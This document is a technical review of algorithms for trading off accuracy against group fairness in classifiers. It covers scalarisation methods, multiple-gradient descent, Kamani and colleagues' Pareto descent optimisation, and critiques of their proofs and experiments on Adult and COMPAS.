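Early methods covered more fairness measures than the complaint suggests. Agarwal and colleagues could handle all four measures from the first section. Their method works for any measure that compares rates within sets of people fixed in advance, such as all the repayers in group A. It does not work for calibration or equal positive predictive values, because these compare rates among people whom the classifier itself approved or gave a certain score. *Classification with Fairness Constraints* (2018) offered another general algorithm with provable guarantees.

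Kamani and colleagues also objected that the method of Agarwal and colleagues takes too much computation for more than two groups. This is true of a shortcut that tries a grid of penalties instead of playing the game. With four groups, the grid has three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalized odds. The full algorithm scales much better because the upper bound on its number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of limits. Under demographic parity, going from two groups to five raises that bound by only about half.

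Agarwal and colleagues said that they could optimise the trade-off between accuracy and any single fairness measure, but left trade-offs among several measures to future research. A developer could add limits for two measures at once, but the guarantees would not help if no useful classifier could meet both.

### Do limits on disparity make models inefficient?

Kamani and colleagues also raised a more technical objection, that minimising error under a fairness limit could end at any inefficient point. They described this as the main practical difficulty with methods such as FERM.

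An exact solution to the problem of minimizing error under a disparity limit is weakly efficient, meaning that no other model has both lower error and lower disparity. Suppose model W has the lowest error of all models with a disparity of at most 0.10. If another model had both lower error and lower disparity than W, it would also meet the limit, so W would not have the lowest error.

A weakly efficient model can still be dominated by a model that ties with it on one measure. For example, two models that meet the limit may tie for the lowest error at 0.20 but have disparities of 0.10 and 0.06, and an optimiser may return the one with 0.10. The developer can fix this by minimising disparity among the models that tie for the lowest error. Zafar and colleagues' maximum-fairness version has the same weakness when γ is large, because many models may then reach a covariance of zero and the objective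 doesn't favour the one with the lowest loss.

Apart from ties, inefficiency arises because the training algorithm solves a different problem from the intended one or doesn't fully solve the intended one. One cause is the use of surrogates, such as covariance in place of disparity. In the previous section's example, model N dominated model M on actual error and disparity, but M's covariance is zero and N's is 0.5, so a strict covariance limit would admit M and exclude N. FERM's linear approximation carries a similar risk.

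Local optima are another cause of inefficiency. *Through the Data Management Lens* (2021) describes a version of Zafar and colleagues' method for equalized odds, which limits the covariance among misclassified people. This limit is not convex, and the heuristic used to solve the problem may stop at one solution when a better one exists. Sampling error can also make a classifier inefficient, as the previous section showed.

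Kamani and colleagues supported their charge with experiments. On the Adult census data, with gender as the group, FERM reached an accuracy of 79.4% with a gap of 1.7 percentage points in true positive rates. The method of Agarwal and colleagues reached 77.5% with a gap of 3.4 points. Kamani and colleagues' new method dominated both, with an accuracy of 79.7% and a gap of 0.2 points. But they ran the grid-search shortcut for Agarwal and colleagues' method instead of the full game, and they trained every model with the surrogate loss of a linear SVM. The results show that these implementations were inefficient on this test data, but exact constrained optimisation could still be sound.

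Their own method also relies on a surrogate, although they present it as free of relaxations. For equal opportunity, it compares the average loss among each group's repayers instead of the true positive rates.

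## How are points on the frontier computed, and which can be missed?

An ordinary training algorithm minimises a single number, but a frontier involves at least two. Developers therefore usually combine error and disparity into one number, a step called scalarisation, and train once for each combination they want to try. Some ways of combining them can never produce certain efficient models.

### Three formulas, three models

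Suppose a bank has three models to choose from. The numbers are invented.

| Model | Error | Disparity |
|---|---|---|
| J | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| K | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| L | 0.20 | 0.05 |

No model dominates another, so all three are efficient.

The simplest formula is the weighted sum, which is the cost from the previous section:

error + λ × disparity

The weighted sum is 0.10 + 0.20λ for J, 0.16 + 0.14λ for K and 0.20 + 0.05λ for L. K's sum is lower than J's only if λ is above 1, and lower than L's only if λ is below about 0.44, so no value of λ gives K the lowest sum. A developer who tried a thousand values of λ would get J for every value below about 0.67 and L for every value above it, and might conclude that the frontier had no points between them.

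On a graph of error against disparity, models with the same weighted sum of the two lie on a straight line. Minimising the sum means sliding that line towards zero until it touches the last available model. K sits in a dent in the frontier, behind the line from J to L, so J or L has a smaller sum than K whatever the weights. A frontier with no dents is convex, and minimising a weighted sum can find every point on it.

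The second method is the limit on disparity from the previous section, which specialists in optimisation call epsilon-constraint:

minimise error subject to disparity ≤ ε

With a limit of 0.15, J is ruled out and K has a lower error than L, so the developer chooses K. Any limit from 0.14 up to just under 0.20 gives the same result. The developer needs some idea of which limits are realistic, because no model here could meet a limit of 0.03. Liu and Vicente (2019), in *The stochastic multi-gradient algorithm for multi-objective optimization*, list this need among the method's drawbacks.

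Chebyshev scalarisation starts from an ideal point that combines the lowest error and the lowest disparity that any model achieves. Here that is (0.10, 0.05), which no single model reaches. The method then minimises the larger of two weighted shortfalls:

max{w₁ × (error − 0.10), w₂ × (disparity − 0.05)}

With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it selects K:

| Model | Error shortfall × 0.6 | Disparity shortfall × 0.4 | Larger value |
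|---|---|---|---|
| J | 0 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| K | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| L | 0.060 | 0 | 0.060 |

These weights are inversely proportional to K's shortfalls of 0.06 and 0.09, so its two weighted shortfalls are equal. Any model with a better score than K would have a smaller shortfall on both objectives and would therefore dominate K. Weights chosen this way work for any efficient model that falls short on both objectives, which is why Chebyshev scalarisation can find models in dents. As with epsilon-constraint, though, a dominated model can tie for the best score, because the score depends only on the larger weighted shortfall.

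### Choosing between two models at random

K is efficient only if the bank has to pick one model and use it for everyone. Suppose it instead uses J for a random 40% of applicants and L for the other 60%. The expected error is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.16, the same as K's. The disparity is at most 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.11, which is less than K's 0.14, so the mixture dominates K. It would be only 0.05 if J and L favoured opposite groups, because the two gaps would partly cancel. (This assumes a measure such as demographic parity, for which each group's rates average in the same way as error.)

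Random mixing can fill any dent like this one, and Agarwal and colleagues used it to make their problem convex. But minimising the weighted sum doesn't determine the proportions of the mixture. If J and L favour the same group, they and all their mixtures have the same weighted sum at λ = 2/3, and at any other λ one of the two models has a lower sum than the other and all the mixtures. A developer who wants a disparity of exactly 0.11 still has to set a limit on disparity.

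Dents in the frontier can also disappear without coin tosses if the developer may use any decision rule. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, varying one multiplier recovers every efficient classifier, each of which uses group-specific thresholds. For demographic parity, the multiplier never needs to exceed the larger group's share of the population. So the weighted sum's inability to find some efficient points matters mainly when the model class is restricted.

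Whether randomised decisions are acceptable depends on the setting. Two applicants with identical files could get opposite decisions, and Wei and Niethammer object to the arbitrariness of fully random classifiers. Mixing J and L is much less arbitrary, because chance only affects applicants on whom the two models disagree. Exactly one model is wrong in each such case, so with error rates of 10% and 20%, they disagree on at most 30% of applicants.

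The case for randomising is strongest when there are too few places for candidates with nearly equal claims, as in a school lottery. It is much weaker when people are owed a reason, as in bail decisions. Applicants might also reapply until the draw goes their way, although the bank could prevent this by fixing each person's draw. The bank could treat all applicants alike by tossing one coin for the whole system, but it would then just be using J or L. Where decisions must be deterministic, K remains efficient, so a method that can find it is worth having.

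### Are most fairness methods weighted sums?

Wei and Niethammer argued that almost all methods that intervene during training minimise error plus λ times unfairness, and therefore miss the same points as the weighted sum. This is true of methods that add a penalty, but less accurate for methods that set a limit. In a convex problem such as Zafar and colleagues' logistic regression, a limit generally has a matching λ, so both approaches find the same models. But in the example above, a limit of 0.15 finds K, which no λ can find.

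Weighted sums are still in use. Rahman, Pan and Foulds (2025), in *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*, train small neural networks to minimise

loss − λ × (w₁R₁ + … + w₈R₈)

where R₁ to R₈ are eight fairness measures, for which higher values are fairer. They want people with different values to negotiate the weights. In a hypothetical case study on COMPAS, they chose settings for a civil rights organisation that brought the ratio of the groups' average predictions to 0.95. Accuracy was 96.1%, compared with 96.6% without any fairness term. Those accuracies are suspiciously high for COMPAS, where models usually get 65% to 70%, so the inputs may have contained information about the outcome.

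Negotiating over weights is also hard because evenly spaced weights often produce unevenly spaced models, even in convex problems, as Liu and Vicente note. With J, K and L, the selected model stays J as λ rises from 0.1 to 0.6, then changes to L by 0.7. People may do better to choose directly among the available models.

Wei and Niethammer tested Chebyshev scalarisation on Adult, with gender and then race as the group, and on COMPAS with race. They measured unfairness as the estimated causal effect of group membership on the network's output, giving most weight to people whose other features could belong to either group. In training, they applied the same idea to the network's internal values. For each dataset, they trained 1,500 networks, one for each of 15 scalarisation weights on each of 100 random data splits, and discarded those that another network dominated on test data.

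Their baseline was adversarial training, in which a second network tries to guess a person's group from the classifier's predictions and the classifier tries to prevent it. This table gives the number of networks left after discarding:

| Method | Adult, gender | Adult, race | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chebyshev, last hidden layer | 44 | 33 | 89 |
| Chebyshev, all hidden layers | 27 | 27 | 53 |
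| Adversarial training | 13 | 9 | 27 |

These counts are weak evidence about Chebyshev scalarisation itself, because the methods differed in more than the formula. The baseline used a different fairness penalty, and its classifier trained on one small batch in each of 200 rounds, while the Chebyshev networks trained for 500 passes through the data. A higher count is also not necessarily better, because one network from a rival method could dominate all 44. Wei and Niethammer acknowledged that their method often produced dominated networks, which they attributed to imperfect training, and that many different weights led to nearly identical networks.

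### Following several slopes at once

Multiple-gradient descent does without a fixed formula. An objective's gradient lists how quickly it rises as each of the model's parameters increases. If g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of error and disparity (or of their surrogates), the method finds the weighted average of the two with the smallest length:

minimise ‖α₁g₁ + α₂g₂‖ subject to α₁, α₂ ≥ 0 and α₁ + α₂ = 1

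The method then takes a small step in the opposite direction. Suppose a model has two parameters, with g₁ = (3, 1) and g₂ = (−1, 1). Lowering the first parameter would reduce error but raise disparity, while lowering the second would reduce both. The shortest average is ¼g₁ + ¾g₂ = (0, 1), so the method leaves the first parameter unchanged and lowers the second.

The method stops when the shortest average is zero, which means the model is Pareto stationary. This condition can be weak. Researchers often measure disparity by the square of Zafar and colleagues' covariance, whose gradient is zero whenever the covariance is zero. Under that measure, every model with zero covariance is Pareto stationary, however many mistakes it makes.

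With large datasets, developers estimate gradients from random batches of examples. Liu and Vicente showed that even if each estimate is right on average, the combined direction is biased, because the weights α₁ and α₂ depend on the same noisy estimates. Larger batches keep this bias under control. Liu and Vicente also proved that for convex objectives the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√k after k steps, as in ordinary training with one objective. For strongly convex objectives, which curve upwards at least as fast as some parabola, it shrinks in proportion to 1/k.

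A single run finds one point, and the developer doesn't know in advance where on the frontier it will be. Liu and Vicente therefore keep a list of models. They run the method several times from each one, getting different results because the batches are random, then delete the dominated models and repeat. The method in *Controllable Pareto Trade-off between Fairness and Accuracy* (2025) instead moves the model towards a requested balance between the two losses, then applies multiple-gradient descent with a penalty for drifting away from that balance.

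Liu and Vicente (2020), in *Accuracy and Fairness Trade-offs in Machine Learning*, tested their list method with logistic regression on 45,222 people from Adult. It almost eliminated the gender gap in approval rates and lowered accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points. They compared it with Zafar and colleagues' method, run at evenly spaced limits, after removing the 70% to 80% of that method's models that were dominated. Across 40 artificial and Adult datasets, the remaining models were slightly closer to the frontier than those from the list method, but the list method covered more of the frontier and took less computing time per efficient model.

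The COMPAS experiment measured equal opportunity, with not reoffending as the positive outcome. The problem was no longer convex, and the limit-based method found no reasonable trade-offs. The most accurate model from the list method wrongly predicted reoffending for 35% of Black defendants who did not reoffend and 17.5% of white ones. At zero covariance, the surrogate indicated perfect fairness, but the rates still differed, at 28% and 23%. These figures come from the training data.

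### Many trade-offs from one training run

Training a separate model for every trade-off is slow, and a bank may want to change its policy later. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *You Only Debias Once*, train one network with two complete sets of parameters, ω₁ for accuracy and ω₂ for fairness. For a trade-off α between 0 and 1, the network uses

(1 − α)ω₁ + αω₂

For each batch of training data, the algorithm draws α at random and reduces the prediction loss plus α times a disparity surrogate. After training, the user can adjust α to change the trade-off. On four tabular datasets, training took 36% longer on average than training one ordinary network, and it doubles the memory needed. On US employment data it took 4.25 seconds, whereas training 100 separate networks would take about 353 seconds. The resulting trade-off curve mostly matched that of 20 separately trained networks, on the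 tabular data and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs.

MOSEL, by Celik, Raimundo and Valera (2026), in *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation*, feeds the desired weights into the later layers of a network as an extra input. The earlier layers learn features that serve every trade-off. Training draws new weights for each batch and can use a smooth version of the Chebyshev formula,

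(1/τ) ln Σ exp(τ wᵢ |fᵢ − uᵢ|)

where fᵢ is the loss on objective i, uᵢ is its ideal value and τ controls how closely the result follows the largest term. MOSEL can therefore aim for points in dents, unlike Han and colleagues' method, which trains on weighted sums. Celik and colleagues report that it needs about as much time and memory as training with a single objective.

Another option is to adjust decisions after training. FairBayes, an existing method, estimates each person's probability of a positive outcome, then searches for group-specific thresholds that meet the disparity limit the user sets. Changing the limit requires only a new search, but the method needs data on each person's group. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* adds a training stage called GFB, designed to make the later adjustments require less computation.

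Suppose parity requires a threshold of 0.70 for one group, although 0.50 would be the most accurate. Approving someone with a probability of 0.68 instead of refusing them raises expected accuracy by 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36. For someone at 0.52, the gain is 0.04. As the bank loosens its limit, the threshold falls from 0.70 and reaches the person at 0.68 first. Accuracy therefore recovers fastest when many people are just below the parity threshold, and GFB trains the network's features to place more people there.

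The researchers compared five methods by hypervolume, the area of the graph that a method's models dominate, measured from a fixed bad point. A larger area is better. EPO and FairBiNN train a new model for each trade-off, while YOTO trains a single network that takes the trade-off as an input.

| Dataset | EPO | FairBiNN | YOTO | FairBayes | GFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.773 | 0.692 | 0.607 | 0.726 | 0.820 |
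| UTKFace | 0.846 | 0.888 | 0.748 | 0.820 | 0.858 |
| Adult | 0.724 | 0.755 | 0.649 | 0.785 | 0.801 |
| COMPAS | 0.819 | 0.841 | 0.644 | 0.760 | 0.816 |

GFB beat both of the other adjustable methods on all four datasets, and FairBiNN did best on two. These results are averages of five runs, and on Adult and COMPAS the difference between the top two methods is smaller than the variation between runs. By a second area measure, GFB also produced the fewest poor trade-offs on every dataset. GFB handles only two groups and does not yet cover equalized odds.

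### Searching across intersecting groups

A model can have similar approval rates for men and women, and for Black and white applicants, while rejecting Black women far more often than any other group. *APFEx* (Mondal, Ansari and Das, 2025) therefore treats every combination of attribute values as a group. Two attributes with two values each make four groups, and ten such attributes would make 1,024, many of them very small.

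APFEx switches between three ways of choosing its next step. It can use the shortest weighted average of the objectives' gradients, as in multiple-gradient descent, or give more weight to whichever objective has been improving most slowly. If progress stalls, it uses random weights.

Mondal and colleagues report "perfect fairness" across intersecting groups on four of their five datasets, but judging by the accuracies, many of these models seem to give everyone the same answer. A constant prediction always has zero disparity, as the bank's classifier U did in the first section. On COMPAS, two versions of APFEx had an accuracy of 0.4578 and a third had 0.5422. These add up to 1, as they would if the first two always gave one answer and the third always gave the other. The accuracies on a heart disease dataset, 0.4243 and 0.5757, also add up to 1. On Adult, the accuracy was about 0.76, which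 is roughly the share of people with low incomes.

The CelebA result is more informative. The task was to predict whether someone was smiling, with groups defined by gender and hair colour. Ordinary training reached 85.9% accuracy, with gaps between groups of about 20 percentage points in both the rate of positive predictions and the true positive rate. The version of APFEx that targeted both gaps reached 84.9% accuracy, with gaps of 2.5 and 0.6 points.

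### Which methods prove efficiency?

| Method | What its proof covers |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum with positive weights | An exact minimum is efficient |
| Epsilon-constraint or Chebyshev | An exact minimum is efficient, unless a tied model dominates it |
| Multiple-gradient descent on convex losses (Liu and Vicente) | Training approaches a point where no model is better on every loss |
| MOSEL (Celik and colleagues) | An exact solution is Pareto stationary |
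| APFEx (Mondal and colleagues) | Training approaches a Pareto stationary point |

All of these proofs concern the losses used in training, not real error and disparity on new data. The proofs in the first two rows are of little use for neural networks because training rarely finds an exact minimum.

MOSEL's theorem also assumes that a single set of early layers can be the best possible for every trade-off, but such a set may not exist. Mondal and colleagues claim convergence to "Pareto-optimal solutions" in their abstract, but their theorem proves only stationarity.

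Wei and Niethammer prove nothing about their trained networks and instead discard the dominated ones. Han and colleagues likewise compare their network with other trained models. The thresholds in FairBayes and GFB would be the best possible for the available features if the estimated probabilities were exactly right. However, the evidence that GFB's trained models are efficient comes from the hypervolume comparison.

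## Can one definition cover every fairness measure?

In 2021, Kamani and colleagues proposed a definition of an efficient fair classifier that a developer can use with any fairness measure. Let w be a model's parameters, L(w) its average loss over everyone, and h₁(w), …, hₖ(w) one or more measures of unfairness, where lower is fairer. The developer puts them all in one list:

h(w) = [L(w), h₁(w), …, hₖ(w)]

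A model is "Pareto efficient fair" if no other model in the class dominates it on this list.

This is the usual definition of Pareto efficiency with overall loss always among the quantities compared, so it describes an accuracy-disparity frontier. The frontier can have more than two dimensions because a developer may include several disparities. Kamani and colleagues compare only models of one type, such as linear classifiers. Wilms and Heitz point out that such methods, which work during training, do not establish efficiency among all possible rules.

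An efficient model doesn't always exist. Kamani and colleagues state in a theorem that one does if every objective has a lower bound, but a lower bound isn't enough. If two objectives both equal e^(−w), neither falls below zero, yet w + 1 always dominates w. Their proof also assumes that the set of parameters is closed and bounded, which rules out this counterexample.

### Writing equal opportunity as a list of losses

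To use the definition with equal opportunity, Kamani and colleagues replace each group's true positive rate with the average loss among its positives. In the bank example, these are the group's repayers. If Lᵢ⁺(w) is that average for group i, each pair of groups contributes one fairness objective:

Hᵢⱼ(w) = φ(Lᵢ⁺(w) − Lⱼ⁺(w))

The function φ turns the difference z between two groups' losses into a penalty. Kamani and colleagues suggest |z|, ½z² or e^(−z), and use smooth functions in their proofs. With ½z², losses of 0.5 and 0.3 give a penalty of ½ × 0.2² = 0.02. The exponential is a poor choice because e^(−z) keeps falling as group i's loss rises above group j's, which rewards a gap in that direction.

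With c groups there are c(c − 1)/2 pairs. Five groups make ten pairs, so the list has eleven objectives including the overall loss. Equalized odds requires another ten for the defaulters, which makes 21. For equal error rates, the developer uses the average loss over everyone in each group, which again gives eleven objectives.

Kamani and colleagues don't work through the case of demographic parity, which ignores the true outcome, but a developer could handle it by calculating each group's loss as if everyone in the group should be approved. Equal positive predictive value is harder to express this way, because it compares people the classifier approved, and that set changes during training. The definition still covers this measure, but the developer would need a different smooth formula before the algorithm could use it.

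Equal losses also don't guarantee equal rates. Suppose each group has two repayers. The model gives both repayers in group 1 a repayment probability of 0.6, and gives those in group 2 probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4. The average log loss is 0.51 in each group, so the penalty is zero. At a threshold of one half, the bank approves both repayers in group 1 but only one in group 2.

Using a separate objective for each pair of groups also affects which models are efficient. Suppose two models have the same overall loss, but the largest gap between any two groups is 0.10 under the first and 0.20 under the second. If the largest gap is the only fairness objective, the first model dominates the second. If each pair's gap is a separate objective, the first no longer dominates when the second has a smaller gap for at least one pair.

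### How the algorithm works

Kamani and colleagues wanted to avoid choosing the weights of a weighted sum in advance, so their algorithm, Pareto descent optimisation (PDO), recalculates them at every step. It does this using multiple-gradient descent, a method from the previous section that *Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning* (2022) credits to a 2012 paper by Désidéri.

Kamani and colleagues present this as a bilevel problem, an optimisation problem with another one inside it. The inner problem is to find the weights αᵢ that make the combined gradient Σ αᵢgᵢ as short as possible, where gᵢ is the gradient of the i-th objective. The outer problem is to minimise the weighted sum of the objectives, which PDO does by stepping against the combined gradient. They solve the inner problem approximately, with K small adjustments to the weights, and analyse how the remaining error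 affects the outer steps.

A small enough step in the direction −d, where d is the shortest combined gradient, lowers every objective unless d is zero. This is because the dot product of d with each objective's gradient is at least ‖d‖². In the previous section's example, g₁ = (3, 1), g₂ = (−1, 1) and d = (0, 1), so both dot products equal 1.

PDO ends at one model, and the developer can't choose where on the frontier it will be. For that, Kamani and colleagues developed a second algorithm, PB-PDO, which takes a preference πᵢ for each objective and looks for an efficient model where

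π₁h₁(w) = π₂h₂(w) = … = πₘhₘ(w)

Here h₁ is the overall loss and m is the number of objectives. A higher preference means the developer wants a lower value of that objective. With preferences of 1 for overall loss and 20 for disparity, a model with a loss of 0.40 and a disparity of 0.02 meets the condition, because both products are 0.40.

PB-PDO measures how far a model is from meeting it. The algorithm converts the products into shares that add up to 1:

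σᵢ = exp(πᵢhᵢ) / Σ exp(πⱼhⱼ)

It then calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, between these shares and equal shares:

Σ σᵢ ln(mσᵢ)

For a model with a loss of 0.30 and a disparity of 0.05, the products are 0.30 and 1.00, the shares are about 0.33 and 0.67, and the divergence is 0.058. PB-PDO adds the divergence as an extra objective.

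This addition can make the algorithm stop too early. If the model meets the preference condition before it reaches the frontier, the divergence has a gradient of zero, so PB-PDO drops it and improves only the original objectives. If the model reaches the frontier in the wrong place, PB-PDO reduces only the divergence, which moves the model roughly along the frontier towards the requested balance. The developer can save the models produced along the way. Kamani and colleagues' convergence theorems cover PDO but not this switching procedure.

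### Stationary, weakly efficient and efficient

Checking whether a model is efficient requires comparing it with every other model in the class. A training algorithm usually has access only to the objectives' values and gradients at the models it has visited, so researchers prove that it reaches a model satisfying a weaker condition. One such condition is weak efficiency, which means that no other model is better on every objective. Another is Pareto stationarity, which means that some weighted average of the gradients is zero, so no direction slopes downward for every objective.

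Every efficient model is weakly efficient, and for smooth objectives every weakly efficient model is stationary. Sampaio (2025), in *Complexity Bounds for Smooth Multiobjective Optimization*, proves that weak efficiency and stationarity are equivalent if all the objectives are convex. *Convergence rates analysis of a multiobjective proximal gradient method* (2020) includes a lemma showing that stationary points are efficient if every objective is strictly convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards with no straight stretches.

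*Controllable Pareto Trade-off between Fairness and Accuracy*, which uses a similar preference method, describes the frontier as a set of stationary solutions, but a stationary solution need not be on the frontier. In *Not All Objectives Are Born Equal*, Varam and AlHajri (2026) constructed a two-parameter problem in which one point minimises both objectives. From three starting points, multiple-gradient descent and four other methods all stopped at stationary points where one objective was still above its minimum.

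Kamani and colleagues prove two convergence results for PDO. Both assume that the objectives and their gradients are bounded and that the gradients change gradually with the parameters. If the objectives are not convex, the squared length of the combined gradient falls below ε after a number of steps proportional to 1/ε, as long as the inner problem is solved accurately enough. Taking more outer steps doesn't remove the inner error, so K has to be large. Sampaio shows that, in the worst case, gradient-based methods can't improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

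If the objectives are convex, the theorem instead bounds a weighted sum of the objectives at the averaged model, where each objective's weight is the smallest it received at any step. These weights need not add up to 1. If every objective had a weight of zero at some step, the sum is zero and the bound would hold for any model.

Both theorems also assume that the inner problem is strongly convex in the weights. This requires that no gradient is a linear combination of the others, which having fewer objectives than parameters does not guarantee, although Kamani and colleagues say it does. At a Pareto stationary point, a weighted average of the gradients is zero, so the assumption fails at the points where the algorithm is supposed to end. With five groups it fails at every model, because the eleven gradients span at most five independent directions, four for differences between groups and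 one for the overall loss.

These problems affect the proofs more than the conclusion. *Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning* reports that Fliege and co-authors had already shown in 2019 that multiple-gradient descent improves all objectives until it reaches a stationary point. The paper also develops a provably convergent version for random batches of data, which Kamani and colleagues had left to future work.

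### Perfectly fair and stuck

For two groups and the squared penalty, the disparity and its gradient are

H(w) = ½(L₁(w) − L₂(w))²

∇H(w) = (L₁(w) − L₂(w)) × (∇L₁(w) − ∇L₂(w))

where L₁ and L₂ are the two groups' losses on whichever people the fairness measure concerns. When the losses are equal, the first factor is zero and so is the whole gradient. Putting all the weight on disparity then gives a combined gradient of zero. Every model with equal group losses is therefore Pareto stationary, however inaccurate it is.

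This problem can stop training before the first step. If all the parameters of a logistic regression start at zero, the model gives everyone a probability of 0.5. Everyone's log loss is then 0.69, so the groups' losses are equal and PDO never updates the parameters. Starting from random parameters avoids this, but training can still stall if the losses become equal later.

More groups make the problem worse. With five groups, one pair of equal losses makes one of the ten fairness gradients zero. The model is then stationary even if the other nine gaps are large.

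Such a model is also weakly efficient, because no other model can have a disparity below zero. It has the same weakness as the tied solutions that a limit on disparity can produce. This matters because Kamani and colleagues criticised methods that use such limits for returning inefficient models.

Their first theorem states that any solution to the bilevel problem is efficient. Models with equal group losses are a counterexample. These models have zero disparity, and the inner problem gives disparity all the weight, so the outer objective is also zero, its lowest possible value. Every such model therefore solves the problem exactly, even if another equally fair model dominates it.

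The proof has two errors. The first is the claim that a dominating model must have a lower weighted sum, which is false if the objectives it improves have zero weight. The second is the use of the same weights for both models, even though the weights in the bilevel problem are recalculated for each model.

Convexity doesn't rescue the result, because the squared difference between two convex losses need not be convex. Take an invented model with one parameter and two groups of equal size, with losses

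L₁(w) = w² and L₂(w) = (w − 3)²/4

Both are convex, but their squared difference is not, because it rises from zero at w = −3 to 9 at w = −1 and falls back to zero at w = 1.

| w | Group 1 loss | Group 2 loss | Overall loss | Disparity | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 9.00 | 9.00 | 9.00 | 0 | Weakly efficient |
| −2 | 4.00 | 6.25 | 5.13 | 2.53 | Only stationary |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 1.44 | 0.90 | 0.58 | Efficient |
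| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | Efficient |

The model at w = 1 has the same disparity as the one at −3 and a ninth of the loss. It has lower loss and lower disparity than the model at −2. But at −2, the gradients of overall loss and disparity are −3.25 and 3.375, and weights of about 0.51 and 0.49 make them cancel, so PDO would stop there. If training started at −4 and took small steps, w would approach −3 and never reach the efficient models between 0.6 and 1.

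This penalty usually cannot be strictly convex, a property that would make every stationary point efficient. A strictly convex function has at most one minimum, but disparity reaches its minimum of zero at every model with equal group losses, and there are usually many such models.

### Does normalising the gradients help?

Kamani and colleagues at one point call gᵢ a "normalized" gradient but don't say how they normalise it. If they divide each gradient by its own length, the disparity gradient always has length 1, so it no longer shrinks toward zero as the losses become equal.

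Suppose a model has two parameters, and the group losses are equal whenever the second parameter is zero. The normalised gradient of overall loss is (0.6, 0.8), and the normalised disparity gradient is (0, 1) when the second parameter is positive and (0, −1) when it is negative. Because both gradients have length 1, their shortest weighted average is their midpoint, which is (0.3, 0.9) on the positive side and (0.3, −0.1) on the negative side. The model therefore moves back and forth across the line where the group losses are equal, but each step also lowers the first parameter and moves the model towards a lower overall loss.

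In general, this zigzag continues until the two gradients point in the same or opposite directions. No small change can then reduce the overall loss to first order while keeping the group losses equal. This is a much more useful stopping condition than equal group losses alone, although the result may be only a local optimum. With one parameter there is no line to move along, so normalising doesn't help in the example with w = −3.

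A small numerical experiment shows the same pattern. *MGDA-Decoupled* (Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska, 2026) tests methods on a problem with two objectives. One is at its minimum everywhere on a circle, and the other is lowest at a single point on that circle. Ordinary multiple-gradient descent stalled near the circle. With gradients scaled to length 1, it zigzagged but reached the best point in 319 steps. The paper's method, which sets the weights from each objective's remaining loss, needed 265.

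Two other kinds of normalisation don't have this effect, because they leave a gradient of zero at zero. *Multi-Gradient Descent for Multi-Objective Recommender Systems* (2020) divides each gradient by the objective's initial loss, and *A global Barzilai and Borwein's gradient normalization descent method for multiobjective optimization* (2024) divides each gradient by its length plus a positive constant.

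Dividing by the exact length also makes the direction change abruptly where a gradient is zero, as *MOLE* (2022) explains. When the losses are exactly equal, the formula divides zero by zero. Kamani and colleagues' proofs assume gradients that change gradually and treat gᵢ as the ordinary gradient, so they don't cover a version of PDO that uses gradients of length 1.

### Results on Adult and COMPAS

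Kamani and colleagues tested PDO on Adult, where the positive outcome is an income above $50,000, and on COMPAS, where it is going two years without reoffending. They compared it with an ordinary linear SVM, FERM and the grid-search version of Agarwal and colleagues' reductions method. The table gives accuracy and the gap in true positive rates on test data, both in percentage points. Figures after ± are the spread across runs, where reported.

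| Method | Adult by gender: accuracy | Gap | COMPAS by sex: accuracy | Gap | COMPAS by race: accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM | 81.2 | 26.2 | 60.4 ± 0.6 | 26.4 ± 2.7 | 60.4 ± 0.6 | 26.4 ± 2.7 |
| FERM | 79.4 | 1.7 | 51.3 ± 4.9 | 9.3 ± 7.2 | 58.6 ± 1.9 | 8.8 ± 6.5 |
| Reductions, grid search | 77.5 ± 0.02 | 3.4 ± 1.7 | 58.1 ± 0.5 | 3.8 ± 2.3 | 58.3 ± 0.9 | 2.6 ± 2.1 |
| PDO | 79.7 ± 0.03 | 0.2 ± 0.3 | 58.7 ± 2.2 | 3.5 ± 2.9 | 60.3 ± 1.2 | 0.8 ± 0.9 |

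PDO has the best average accuracy and gap of the three fair methods in every experiment. Its most convincing result is on Adult, where it lost 1.5 points of accuracy compared with the ordinary SVM but nearly eliminated a 26-point gap. The overall true positive rate also fell, so the model correctly identified fewer high earners. PDO evidently did not get stuck at a useless model here, but this doesn't show that the model it found was efficient.

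On COMPAS with sex as the protected attribute, PDO beats the reductions method by 0.6 points of accuracy and 0.3 points of disparity. Both differences are well within the spread, so the experiment doesn't support the claim that PDO dominates in all three cases. PDO's advantage is larger with race as the protected attribute, but the spreads in the gap still overlap.

The ordinary SVM's results for sex and race are identical. One model could have the same accuracy in both columns, but its gaps between sexes and between races are very unlikely to match to four decimal places, with the same spread. One pair of figures was probably copied by mistake, in which case the size of PDO's improvement is unknown for one of the two.

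The COMPAS accuracies are also surprisingly low. Kamani and colleagues' appendix lists 1,838 positive and 3,440 negative outcomes. If the test data had the same proportions, labelling everyone negative would be right 65% of the time with no gap, and would dominate every method in the table. But these counts may be wrong. The appendix gives an incorrect total for the negatives, and Chouldechova's reoffending rates for Black and white defendants suggest that the two outcomes are much closer to equally common. Giving everyone the same label would then be right about 54% of the time, and PDO's model would at least be more accurate.

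Kamani and colleagues ran the experiment with five racial groups on the Adult dataset, using all eleven objectives. They report that PDO raised true positive rates and equalized them across groups, with slightly more false positives and accuracy close to that of ordinary training. However, the test data contain only 16 high earners classified as American Indian or Eskimo and 21 classified as "Other". One person changes the true positive rate by about six percentage points in the first group and five in the second, so the data can't show that the rates are equal to within a few points.

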